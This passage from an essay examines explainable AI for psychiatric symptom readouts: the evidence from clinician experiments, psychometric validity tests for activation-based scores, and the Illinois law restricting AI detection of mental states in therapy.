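The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that explainable tools are less accurate. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point to a stroke-prediction model that is as easy to read as an ordinary clinical scoring sheet and matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Computing a readout doesn't change the model's written answer, so using one reduces accuracy only if clinicians rely on the readout instead of the answer and the readout is less accurate.

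The comparison with drugs is also imperfect, because a language model seems closer to an X-ray machine than to a pill. Cinà and colleagues point out that only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because the machines can fail in ways that an operator has to control. A model's accuracy can fall when its inputs change, whereas a lithium tablet is much the same in every hospital.

Defenders of testing can reply by proposing more demanding tests. A developer would state the task for which a tool has proved accurate, much as a drug label lists the drug's uses. The developer would also test the tool on varied groups of patients, compare it with usual care in a trial, and keep checking it after release. Few psychiatric tools come close to meeting this standard. In *AI as a Task-Replacing Tool for Psychiatric Care*, the psychiatrist Christoph Correll (2026), who is also chief medical officer of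 a company building such a system, wants evidence that these systems outperform usual care. The article on his views cites a 2025 review of 84 AI products for decision support in mental health care. Only seven had clearance from American, European or British regulators, and the reviewers found just five published validation studies for those seven.

McCoy and colleagues, whose case Cinà and colleagues restate, start from evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomized trials above reasoning about mechanisms. An explanation of a model's output is a kind of reasoning about mechanisms, so a trial should count for more. This seems right, but it doesn't make explanations worthless. Cinà and colleagues call testing versus explaining a false choice because developers can do both.

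Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Defenders of testing take this as evidence that theories of disease are poor guides to what will work. Cinà and colleagues take it as a reason not to fill slow, expensive trials with tools that nobody understands, and they would use explanations to weed out implausible models first. Both can be right, because a theory too weak to show that a model works may still be good enough to rule out one that relies on something absurd.

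### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency can't justify trust by itself. They imagine an opaque algorithm, A, and a tool, P, that draws a heatmap or a decision tree to show how A works. Their argument has these steps:

1. P's picture gives a clinician a reason to trust A only if the clinician has a reason to think the picture is accurate.
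2. The picture can't supply that reason, because P might leave out important variables and still produce something convincing.
3. Another tool for checking P would need checking too.
4. So transparency alone can't justify trust in A.

Computational reliabilism is a proposal to judge an algorithm by how often it is right instead of how it works. On this view, a doctor can justifiably believe an algorithm's recommendation of a chemotherapy dose if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. As evidence of this, researchers can compare the algorithm's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether the results are an artefact of how the model was built, look at its past successes and failures, and ask experts to judge it.

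The argument applies only partly to the Symptom Vectors. Zhu and colleagues' formula is a weighted sum, so nobody needs a further tool to see how it works. The label needs support, though, because inspecting the formula won't show why anyone should call one of its coefficients "mood". Researchers can escape the regress by experiment. When Tigges and colleagues replaced the sentiment part of a model's activation, the model's prediction often reversed, which gave them evidence about the direction that didn't depend on how it looked. So people can justify claims about a model's internals by testing them, much as Durán and Jongsma recommend for outputs.

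Durán and Jongsma say that reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they also describe transparency as "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Their case would be stronger if they treated transparency as just one more kind of evidence, and few defenders of explainable AI would object to that.

A more serious difficulty is that an algorithm's reliability depends on which patients it is used for. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The same problem arises within a single clinic. A depression score might be accurate for nine patients in ten overall but for a much smaller share of those who are over 80 or speaking in their second language. A clinician with an 85-year-old patient needs to know how accurate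 the score is for similar patients, and a validation study may have included too few of them to measure this.

Durán and Jongsma conclude that a doctor needs more than a reliable prediction before acting on it. If an algorithm warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, and another may wait for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They focus on the gap between being justified in believing a prediction and being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma say that their critics' most common worries were about using reliabilism as an alternative to transparency and about whether it is sufficient for trust.

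### What a clinician can learn from one explanation

In a 2021 paper on the "false hope" of explainable AI, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that clinicians can't use a heatmap to decide whether a particular prediction is right (as summarized by Cinà and colleagues). A heatmap marks the part of an image that most influenced the prediction, but it doesn't show what the model detected there. If it highlights a kidney, the clinician has to guess whether the model recognized the kidney or something irrelevant in the same place, and people tend to make such guesses in line with what they already believe.

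The argument allows explanations that cover many cases at once. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a write-up of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems and to catch their flaws. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, are more positive about explanations of finished models, which they consider useful though no "silver bullet".

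Cinà and colleagues reply that the problem arises mostly with images, because a single pixel has no meaning. Items in a health record, such as body mass index or blood glucose, are meaningful to a doctor, who can judge whether the model was sensible to rely on them.

A symptom readout has a name and a number, as a glucose value does, but chemists established what "glucose" means independently of any AI model. The name of a Symptom Vector came from the researchers who chose the text. Zhu and colleagues' passages about mood typically scored highest on suicidality. If a patient who described only low mood got the same result, a clinician might reread the patient's words for signs of suicidal thinking and might well find something that seemed to fit.

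### Experiments with clinicians

If the critics are right, explanations shouldn't do much to help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Several experiments have tested this, mostly outside psychiatry.

The best-known study is a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half saw only the AI model's predictions, and the other half also saw heatmaps of the chest X-rays. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its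 heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls for AI tools whose reasoning clinicians can review, but in this trial a visible sign of faulty reasoning didn't reliably lead clinicians to reject the prediction.

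Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, ran the experiment closest to depression care. They asked 220 clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, one wrong for every two right ones. Five experts had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (a poor choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and a clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

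Some recommendations came without an explanation and others with one of three kinds. The placebo explanation was only a statement that the recommendation drew on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature explanation listed four items from the patient's history that supposedly influenced the model. The third kind gave relevant prescribing rules. Mean accuracy was 0.357 without any recommendation, and the table gives the means with one.

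| Explanation shown | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Features of the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy overall. Correct ones didn't significantly raise it, and clinicians ignored most of them. Always following the advice would have given an accuracy of 0.667, but clinicians averaged 0.356 across all the cases with advice, no better than without it.

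Clinicians' score of 0.262 is significantly lower than the 0.357 they scored unaided, but the study doesn't establish that listing features was worse than giving no explanation. The 95% confidence intervals for those two conditions overlap heavily (0.214 to 0.310 with features listed and 0.250 to 0.345 with no explanation). The experiment does show that a short, readable list of reasons didn't stop clinicians from following bad advice.

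Their confidence hardly changed, averaging 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. Clinicians who knew more about machine learning were more confident and found the recommendations more useful, but chose slightly worse drugs.

Results from imaging are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (about 16%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with predictions and heatmaps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

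The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases, either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Those who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

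Part of that advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its steps and in 75% when it didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step explanations had no significant effect. However, this restriction also removed cases where the advice could have mattered most. The advantage remained in another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's errors.

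They conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors, but their results for wrong advice offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain answer. When given a list of five possible diagnoses, radiologists accepted the wrong top answer 80% of the time.

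Explanations may still help clinicians adjust their confidence. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), clinicians identified genetic syndromes from photographs. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose more after correct predictions and fell more after incorrect ones. But the uncertainty was large, and accuracy followed similar trends with and without explanations.

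*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for detecting psychosis risk, with explanations developed with clinicians who assess that risk. The system takes the transcript of an interview designed to detect people at high risk, divides it by symptom and has a language model summarize each part in the third person. A smaller model then classifies the person as high-risk or healthy. The researchers trained and tested the system on 943 transcripts from 581 people aged 12 to 30. Accuracy was over 90%, but about 84% of the people were high-risk, so labelling everyone high-risk would have been nearly as accurate. One version of the system correctly identified 93% of high-risk transcripts and 81% of healthy ones.

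Fong and colleagues explained the classifications with SHAP, a method that scores each word's contribution to a prediction. They asked 28 clinical experts to rate several ways of presenting the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Charts of individual words averaged 2.18 and coloured transcripts 2.50. A bar chart of symptoms, the format most like a set of Symptom Vector scores, averaged 3.71. Showing the sentence that most supported a high-risk label averaged 4.25, and the symptom chart with a short narrative scored highest, at 4.32.

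A second language model had written that narrative. The experts gave their highest ratings to a format that included it, and their lowest to the formats closest to the classifier's own calculation. Durán and Jongsma's worry applies here, since a narrative can be easy to follow and still misrepresent why the classifier reached its result. The ratings are useful to anyone designing a display, but Fong and colleagues didn't measure whether any format improved decisions or helped the experts notice errors.

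None of these experiments tested an activation readout, so they provide only indirect evidence about one. Heatmaps, feature lists and SHAP relate a prediction to the input, and a step-by-step explanation is more written output, whereas a readout is an additional score. The clinician would see a number for suicidality and have to decide whether to act on it, so in practice a readout might work more like the recommendations in Jacobs and colleagues' study than like an explanation. If so, the worrying result is that accuracy fell after wrong recommendations, whatever explanation came with them.

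### Clinicians, developers and auditors

Cinà and colleagues argue that testing alone can't prevent people from losing control of medical AI, and that people other than the bedside clinician also use explanations. This is the best reply to the critics of explainability, and some of them, including Ghassemi, already accept part of it.

Developers can look for shortcuts before anyone uses a tool. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. These patients did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The low risk would have matched the hospitals' records, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home could have endangered them. The researchers chose a less accurate model whose weight for asthma they could see and change.

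Defenders of testing reply that the test was at fault. Records of who died under usual care can't show who would die without that care, so nobody had tested the network for that decision. They are right, but somebody still has to notice the mismatch between the test and the decision, and a visible weight with the wrong sign makes that easier.

Zhu and colleagues used activations this way to detect the effect of PROCEED's bullet points. A developer could also check whether a depression score depends on the transcript's length or the patient's dialect. Researchers could test how well readouts do this by training models to use known shortcuts, then seeing whether developers find more of those shortcuts with a readout than by studying outputs alone.

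Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could also show people who run clinical trials which patient characteristics to balance between the arms of a trial. For example, if a depression tool turned out to depend heavily on complaints about sleep, they could make sure that both arms had similar numbers of people with insomnia.

A readout could show when the model is likely to be unreliable for an individual patient. Software could compare the activation for a new transcript with those from the validation study, and withhold the score if the difference was too large. The clinician would then conduct a full interview, without having to interpret the activation. Correll describes a system with a similar safeguard that doesn't use activations. It asks for missing information, such as any history of mania, before recommending a treatment.

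Such a warning would need its own test to show that the model makes more errors on the cases the warning flags. Cinà and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates of a model's uncertainty did not reliably detect unfamiliar cases in tables of medical data.

Auditors, who might work for a hospital or a regulator, would look at many patients over time. They could check whether readouts drift after a clinic changes its intake questions, or whether men and women with the same PHQ-9 total get different scores. They could do much of this with written answers too. A readout would help most where few patients have had a reference assessment, because auditors couldn't just count errors. But auditors would need access to the activations. Anyone can record these from an open model like Gemma, but commercial chat services generally return only text. A hospital that used such a service would depend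 on the company to run the audit or give an outside auditor access to the model.

The evidence is weakest for clinicians using a readout themselves. They could most plausibly use it as a second opinion on the model's written answer. If the model writes that a patient has no suicidal thoughts but the suicidality score is high, rereading the transcript takes a few minutes and could matter a great deal. Rereading is worth doing routinely only if such disagreements point to errors more often than chance. Zhu and colleagues didn't ask Gemma for written assessments, so their results can't show whether the disagreements do. Researchers could find out by repeating Jacobs and colleagues' experiment with interview transcripts and deliberately making some of the readouts wrong.

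## The case for treating a readout as a psychological test

Researchers can check a stroke model's predictions against who later had a stroke, but they can't observe low mood directly, and the PHQ-9 and the HAM-D only estimate it. Psychometrics, the study of how to build and check psychological tests, developed largely to deal with this problem. In the psychometric view, a suicidality score computed from activations is a test score, so its makers have to show what it measures, even if they can see the formula that produces it.

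### What a score's name claims

A construct is an attribute that people are assumed to have and that should show in their test performance, such as anxiety or cheerfulness. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating, but if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might sweat too.

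The tester then needs other results. In the example, scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with how badly people think under painful electric shocks (0.55), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the attribute it is said to measure. Evidence for it comes from a pattern of correlations like this one, not from a single correlation.

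Calling a coefficient "suicidality" makes the larger kind of claim. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, applies the same requirement to any way of documenting people's behaviour or attributes, including computerized reports. He treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, so a readout could be valid for sorting research transcripts but not for monitoring a patient. An assessment can be too narrow and miss relevant signs, as when a transcript omits a patient's hand-wringing, or too broad and pick up irrelevant features, as when activations respond to bullet points.

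Messick thinks that studying the processes behind test responses may provide the most illuminating evidence of all, which is some encouragement to people who study model internals. But he means the processes by which the person taking the test arrives at an answer, whereas activations belong to the model, which is the scorer. Activations are more like a clinician's notes from rating an interview, which may explain the rating but can't show that the patient was candid.

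*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five sources of evidence that professional testing standards recognize: a test's content, the processes behind responses, the internal structure of the scores, their relations to other variables, and the consequences of using them. Zhu and colleagues have good evidence on content, a little on internal structure, and none on relations to other measures.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) shows what can go wrong when people in computing skip this work. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care using models that treated future cost as a stand-in for need. Black patients had often cost less than white patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. Under one model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this, because cost understated Black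 patients' needs.

Probes have a similar problem. Suppose $T$ is 1 if a passage describes suicidal thoughts and 0 if it doesn't, and $N$ is 1 if it is in the first person and 0 if it isn't. One probe's score is $T$ and another's is $T + 0.5N$. The second probe gives suicidal passages 1 or 1.5 and the others 0 or 0.5, so both probes have a perfect AUC of 1. But rewriting a first-person passage in the third person lowers the second probe's score by 0.5 without changing the symptom.

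Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, makes this argument and measures the effect in real models. In one test, Klein trained probes to score opinions of a restaurant's service, using reviews in which opinions of service and food usually matched. Several probes for Qwen2.5-7B were statistically tied for accuracy, but rewriting only the comments about food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. The effect was much smaller when the training reviews did not link the two opinions.

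### Seven tests for a symptom readout

For a symptom readout, the theory amounts to roughly seven tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. The cut-offs are partly a matter of judgement, so developers should set them before collecting data.

1. Scores should stay about the same when the wording changes and the content doesn't. Researchers would collect a few hundred statements from patients, write paraphrases that clinicians accept as equivalent, and write other versions in which the symptom really is different. Klein also swaps neutral words for synonyms, to see how much any edit moves a score. A readout fails if paraphrases move it nearly as much as real changes in the symptom do.

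2. Patients whose condition hasn't changed should get similar scores on two occasions. Researchers would record two interviews a few days apart and have a clinician confirm that the patient was no better or worse. A fixed formula doesn't guarantee similar scores, because patients don't produce the same transcript twice. Li, Chen and colleagues, in their survey of language models as psychological measures, put the reliability needed for high-stakes clinical decisions at 0.90. A readout well below that shouldn't guide decisions about individual patients.

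3. The readout should agree with other measures of the same symptom. Patients would talk freely in one session, and fill in a questionnaire and see a clinician in another. For sleep, they could also keep a diary. Two questionnaires about the same attribute usually correlate above 0.50, and two different methods above 0.30, according to Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*. A readout that can't reach 0.30 probably measures something else.

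4. It should agree less with measures of different symptoms. This requires scores for several symptoms from the same patients, by both methods. If the suicidality readout follows a mood questionnaire as closely as it follows a suicidality questionnaire, its name is wrong.

5. A given score should mean the same thing across languages, dialects, ages and sexes. Researchers would recruit enough patients from each group, have clinicians assess them in their own language, and compare readouts at equal levels of severity. The readout fails if, say, men over 70 score consistently lower than young women who are just as ill. Zhu and colleagues describe scores from different collections of text as directly comparable because the formula is always the same, but people who talk about depression differently can get different scores from the same formula.

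6. A score should correspond to a known level of severity. This needs a sample running from healthy people to severely ill patients, a rule for converting readouts into, for example, MADRS points, and a second clinic in which to check the rule. If patients with a predicted MADRS score of 20 turn out to average 30, the calibration has failed.

7. Scores should move when treatment works. Researchers could add recordings to a treatment trial and score each visit with both the readout and the MADRS. A readout that falls no further in patients who recover than in patients who stay ill is useless for follow-up, even if it passed every other test.

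Changing only what a text states about a person is an easier check than the fifth. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with race, gender, age, religion and economic status, and compares the quality of the emotional support that models offer. The same edits could show whether a readout reacts to a demographic label, but only real patients can show whether an 80-year-old farmer and a student describe the same illness in different words.

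Messick doesn't require every form of evidence when some of it can't be obtained and the rest makes a compelling case. A readout meant only for sorting research transcripts could do without the seventh test, but one meant for following suicidal patients through treatment would need it.

### A readout that agrees with everything

The third and fourth tests work best together. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that any test score reflects both an attribute and the method used to measure it. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated with ratings of their voices at 0.63, which is implausibly high, presumably because the raters let a general impression of each teacher affect every rating. Separating the attribute from the method requires measuring at least two attributes, each by at least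 two methods.

The table gives invented correlations for 200 imaginary patients. Three separate probes score mood, somatic symptoms and suicidality from interviews about everyday life, and the patients fill in a questionnaire on each. The figures in parentheses are each measure's correlation with itself on retesting, and the bold figures are the correlations between probe and questionnaire scores for the same symptom.

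| | Readout, mood | Readout, somatic | Readout, suicidality | Questionnaire, mood | Questionnaire, somatic | Questionnaire, suicidality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout, mood | (0.92) | | | | | |
| Readout, somatic | 0.82 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Readout, suicidality | 0.80 | 0.79 | (0.88) | | | |
| Questionnaire, mood | **0.56** | 0.55 | 0.54 | (0.86) | | |
| Questionnaire, somatic | 0.47 | **0.48** | 0.46 | 0.50 | (0.80) | |
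| Questionnaire, suicidality | 0.42 | 0.41 | **0.43** | 0.45 | 0.35 | (0.78) |

All three bold figures are well above 0.30, so the readouts pass the convergence test. A paper that reported only those figures would make the readouts look successful.

The other figures show that the readouts fail on discrimination. Campbell and Fiske require each bold figure to exceed every other readout–questionnaire correlation in its row and column. The mood readout narrowly meets this requirement. But the somatic readout correlates more strongly with the mood questionnaire (0.55) than with the somatic one (0.48), and the suicidality readout correlates less with the suicidality questionnaire than with any other. The readouts correlate with one another at about 0.80, while the questionnaires correlate at 0.35 to 0.50, so patients' answers separate the symptoms much better than the readouts do.

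The most likely explanation is that all three probes measure general distress. If so, anyone in great distress would get a high suicidality score, while a calm patient who was planning suicide might not. The Symptom Vectors couldn't fail this way, because their three scores add up to about 1 and so can't all rise together.

### Criterion overlap

Agreement with a questionnaire is much weaker evidence for a readout if the questionnaire's questions prompted the text being read. Suppose a clinician asks the MADRS question about sleep, and a patient answers that she wakes at three every night and loses at least two hours of sleep. The clinician scores the item 4. A model reads her answer and also scores it 4. This shows that the model can grade such an answer as a clinician would, but not that it could detect insomnia while she talked about her job. If she exaggerated, both scores would be too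 high but would still agree.

This is criterion overlap, the inflated agreement that arises when an instrument's own questions prompted the text or when the text copies them. Li, Hussain and colleagues call studies of this kind "Mirror" evaluations. To see how much the overlap matters, they gave 110 people at a university two interviews in one session. One covered life history, and the other asked ten yes-or-no questions about major depression. Language models then used each transcript to predict the person's score on the ten questions.

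Predictions from the answers to the ten questions were nearly perfect, and predictions from the life histories were less accurate. But the two sets agreed about equally well with an independent measure, the PHQ-9, which the participants had filled in separately. The life histories had some overlap too, since the interviewers had asked about sleep, eating and mental health.

Li, Hussain and colleagues conclude that a Mirror evaluation tests reliability, meaning whether a model can act as a second rater. This fits Campbell and Fiske's account, which defines reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with many comparisons falling in between.

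Nine of the 51 excerpts used to build the Symptom Vectors came from the PHQ-9. If researchers also prompted patients with PHQ-9 questions and compared the readouts with PHQ-9 totals, the same wording would appear in the vectors, the patients' text and the criterion. A sound study would score transcripts of patients talking about other topics, and have someone who hadn't seen the transcripts assess the patients.

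### Would the questionnaires pass?

Supporters of readouts can fairly object that psychologists' own instruments would fail some of these tests. Campbell and Fiske themselves found the published data mostly disappointing. In one study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. Sixty years later, the Replication Index blog post *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) made the complaint about the whole field.

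*ALIGNS* (2025) used a language model to compare 31 questionnaire items on anxiety with 35 on depression. The average correlation was 0.75 among the anxiety items, 0.78 among the depression items and 0.68 between the two sets. One anxiety item, "I felt indecisive", grouped with the depression items. These figures describe how a model represents the items' wording, not how patients answer them, so they are weak evidence against the scales. They apply more directly to a readout built from the wording of such items, which may not separate anxiety from depression.

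The objection does show that disagreement with a questionnaire needn't count against a readout. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about tests that disagree with experts. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, and see no reason to consider that gesture a better sign of rigidity than a test result.

A new measure can replace the one used to validate it. People trusted early thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, giving nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material, and physicists eventually explained why they worked. Nobody now checks a thermometer against touch. A readout could replace the HAM-D in the same way, perhaps by giving more consistent scores and predicting relapse better.

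But thermometers gained their position through results like these, and a readout would have to do the same. Because existing scales have faults, a readout should be compared with several measures instead of one. It still needs that comparison, especially since the PHQ-9 has at least been checked against independent interviews with hundreds of patients.

### What researchers have tested so far

Researchers have done little of this work for language models of any kind. In studies of personality, Li, Chen and colleagues find the most support for agreement with questionnaires. They say test–retest reliability, discrimination between closely related attributes and prediction of real-world outcomes are largely untested. It is also unclear whether scores mean the same thing across cultures, since most studies use English text from Western populations.

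For mental health, they find partial support for agreement with existing labels, but little work on predicting later outcomes or distinguishing between diagnoses. Written answers also have a repeatability problem that a readout avoids. Even with settings meant to remove randomness, the reliability of repeated judgements of identical inputs often falls below 0.70.

Luongo and colleagues have tested projection-based scores more thoroughly than most. They compared the scores with questionnaires, and they also split each person's responses in half and checked whether the halves agreed. Agreement was high for chosen words, short phrases, and free text when they averaged the scores of its sentences, but markedly lower for free text scored as a whole. Zhu and colleagues average activations over a whole passage, so they would need to check whether their scores have the same weakness.

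*EviDial* (2026) includes a multitrait-multimethod analysis of nine depression symptoms under five assessment protocols, although it concerns whether a symptom can be assessed from a dialogue, not how severe the symptom is. Judgements of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, and judgements of different symptoms under the same protocol at 0.31. The first average should be higher than the second, and it was in both Chinese (0.84 and 0.51) and English (0.55 and 0.05), though both averages were lower in English. The Chinese and English dialogues also differed in their sources, instruments and participants, so the study makes no claim about whether the judgements mean the same in both languages.

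Zhu and colleagues could begin the first test without recruiting anyone. They already have the original and the third-person rewrite of each of their 423 new passages, but they report scores only for the rewrites. Scoring the originals too would show how much rewording changes each symptom score.

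## The case for restricting machine inference of mental states

Some people would want the law to restrict a readout even if it passed all seven tests and its suicidality score was as accurate as a careful psychiatrist's judgement. They think people should have a say in who finds out that they are depressed, and a more accurate readout reveals more. Someone can dismiss a worrying score as a machine's mistake, but an employer or an insurer is less likely to believe them if the tool is known to be accurate.

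### Consent, silent use and unwanted help

Patients who fill in the PHQ-9 know what the form is for. A patient who has thought about suicide can answer 0 to the question about it, perhaps because she fears being sent to hospital. A readout takes away her choice to withhold these thoughts, since it can score what she says about her job or her marriage. It would be most useful for patients who hide suicidal thoughts, but these patients have most clearly not agreed to reveal them.

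Agreeing to a recording is different from agreeing to a symptom score. In an abstract on Legal Theory Blog, *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Travis Gilly cites evidence on AI tools that listen to appointments and write the notes. Consent to these tools fell from 81.6% to 55.3% when patients learned what the tool was, where the audio went and which companies were involved. Some patients who accept note-taking would presumably refuse a suicidality score.

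Patients also talk about other people in therapy. If a patient says that her husband hasn't got out of bed for a week, a readout may detect his symptoms, although he has never met the therapist.

Outside a clinic, anyone who runs a model can compute a readout on any conversation the model processes. Scoring a passage on the three Symptom Vectors takes about 16,000 multiplications once the activations have been averaged, while Gemma-3-27B needs roughly 27 billion for every token it reads. Users would see no sign of the scoring in the model's reply. A company that provides a writing assistant to its staff could score every employee who uses it, and could run old transcripts through the model to score people who left years ago. The company could also use a hidden prompt to ask the model for a written assessment, so the danger isn't unique to readouts, but a readout adds almost no computation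 to what the model already does.

False alarms are another worry, because a high suicidality score could bring the police to someone's door, lead to an involuntary hospital stay, or leave a note in a medical record that affects later care. The Symptom Vectors would cause many false alarms, given how high they typically score suicidality. Unlike the objection about consent, this one depends on accuracy. Developers could reduce the harm with better calibration, and clinics could require a clinician to talk to the patient before anyone acts on a score.

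Even a correct alarm can bring help a person doesn't want. Many people have passing thoughts of death that they would discuss with a therapist but not with a crisis team. If they expect software to score every sentence, they may stop talking freely, which would make the therapy worse and the readout less accurate.

The objection about consent is weaker in a clinic than elsewhere. Therapists routinely infer mental states without asking permission, for example from a patient's slow speech. People who see a therapist expect this, but someone who asks a chatbot to improve a job application does not. This suggests that the law should be stricter with employers and technology companies than with therapists, but the best-known American ban applies only to therapists and similar professionals.

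### The Illinois Act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Its stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy against unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. The state regulator's announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025), also mentions protecting the jobs of human providers. Both purposes differ from keeping mental states private.

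Under the Act, a licensed professional may not let AI do any of four things:

1. make independent therapeutic decisions
2. communicate therapeutically with clients
3. generate treatment plans or recommendations without the professional's review and approval
4. "detect emotions or mental states".

According to the Illinois General Assembly's legislative history, *Therapy Resources Oversight* (2025), a House committee added the last ban to the bill in March 2025. The amended bill later passed both chambers without a vote against.

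Licensed professionals include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists, music therapists and advanced practice psychiatric nurses. The same committee removed physicians from the definition, so the ban doesn't apply to psychiatrists, but it does apply to psychiatric nurses who may be treating similar patients. Gilly argues that legislators wrote this exemption knowingly. The exemption is hard to justify on grounds of consent or privacy, since patients have the same interest in both, whoever treats them.

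Professionals may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it for "supplementary support", which includes writing therapy notes, finding referrals and, subject to their review, analysing anonymized data to track progress or identify trends. If a session is recorded or transcribed, the professional must first tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what specific purpose, and get the client's written consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent, and clients can withdraw their consent. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

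The Act would almost certainly prevent an Illinois therapist from using a symptom readout on a client's session, even if the therapist reviewed every score. The exception for professional review and approval applies to the ban on treatment plans, not the ban on detection. The client's consent wouldn't make the readout legal either, because the consent rule governs supplementary support and doesn't lift any of the four bans.

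The Act also applies to a broad range of software. It takes its definition of AI from the state's Human Rights Act, quoted in National Law Review's *Illinois Becomes the First State to Regulate the Use of AI* (2025). The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. That includes a language model with a readout attached, but probably not a program that only adds up a patient's PHQ-9 answers.

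If a therapist uses a readout's score to learn about a client, the developer has a weak defence in arguing that the readout only scores a text and the therapist does the detecting. The argument would be better for a score that covered only sleep or appetite, since the Act doesn't define "mental states" and broken sleep isn't obviously one.

The Act doesn't define "detect" either, and the word can't cover everything that happens inside a model. The Act allows AI to draft therapy notes, and a model drafting one is likely to represent the client's low mood in its activations. The most sensible reading is that software detects a mental state when it reports one to somebody. This would cover both a readout of the activations and a written answer that the client seems depressed, so Illinois therapists would gain nothing legally by choosing one method over the other.

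Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that enforcement depends on public complaints and that the therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois. Complaints are a reasonable way to find chatbots that advertise therapy, but they are less likely to expose a therapist who runs a readout on session transcripts, because clients couldn't notice it.

The Act has no exception for research, so a psychologist who used clients' sessions to validate a readout might break the law. A 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt approved studies at academic medical centres until 2030. Participants would have to give informed consent, and a licensed professional would remain responsible for their care.

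### What other states kept and dropped

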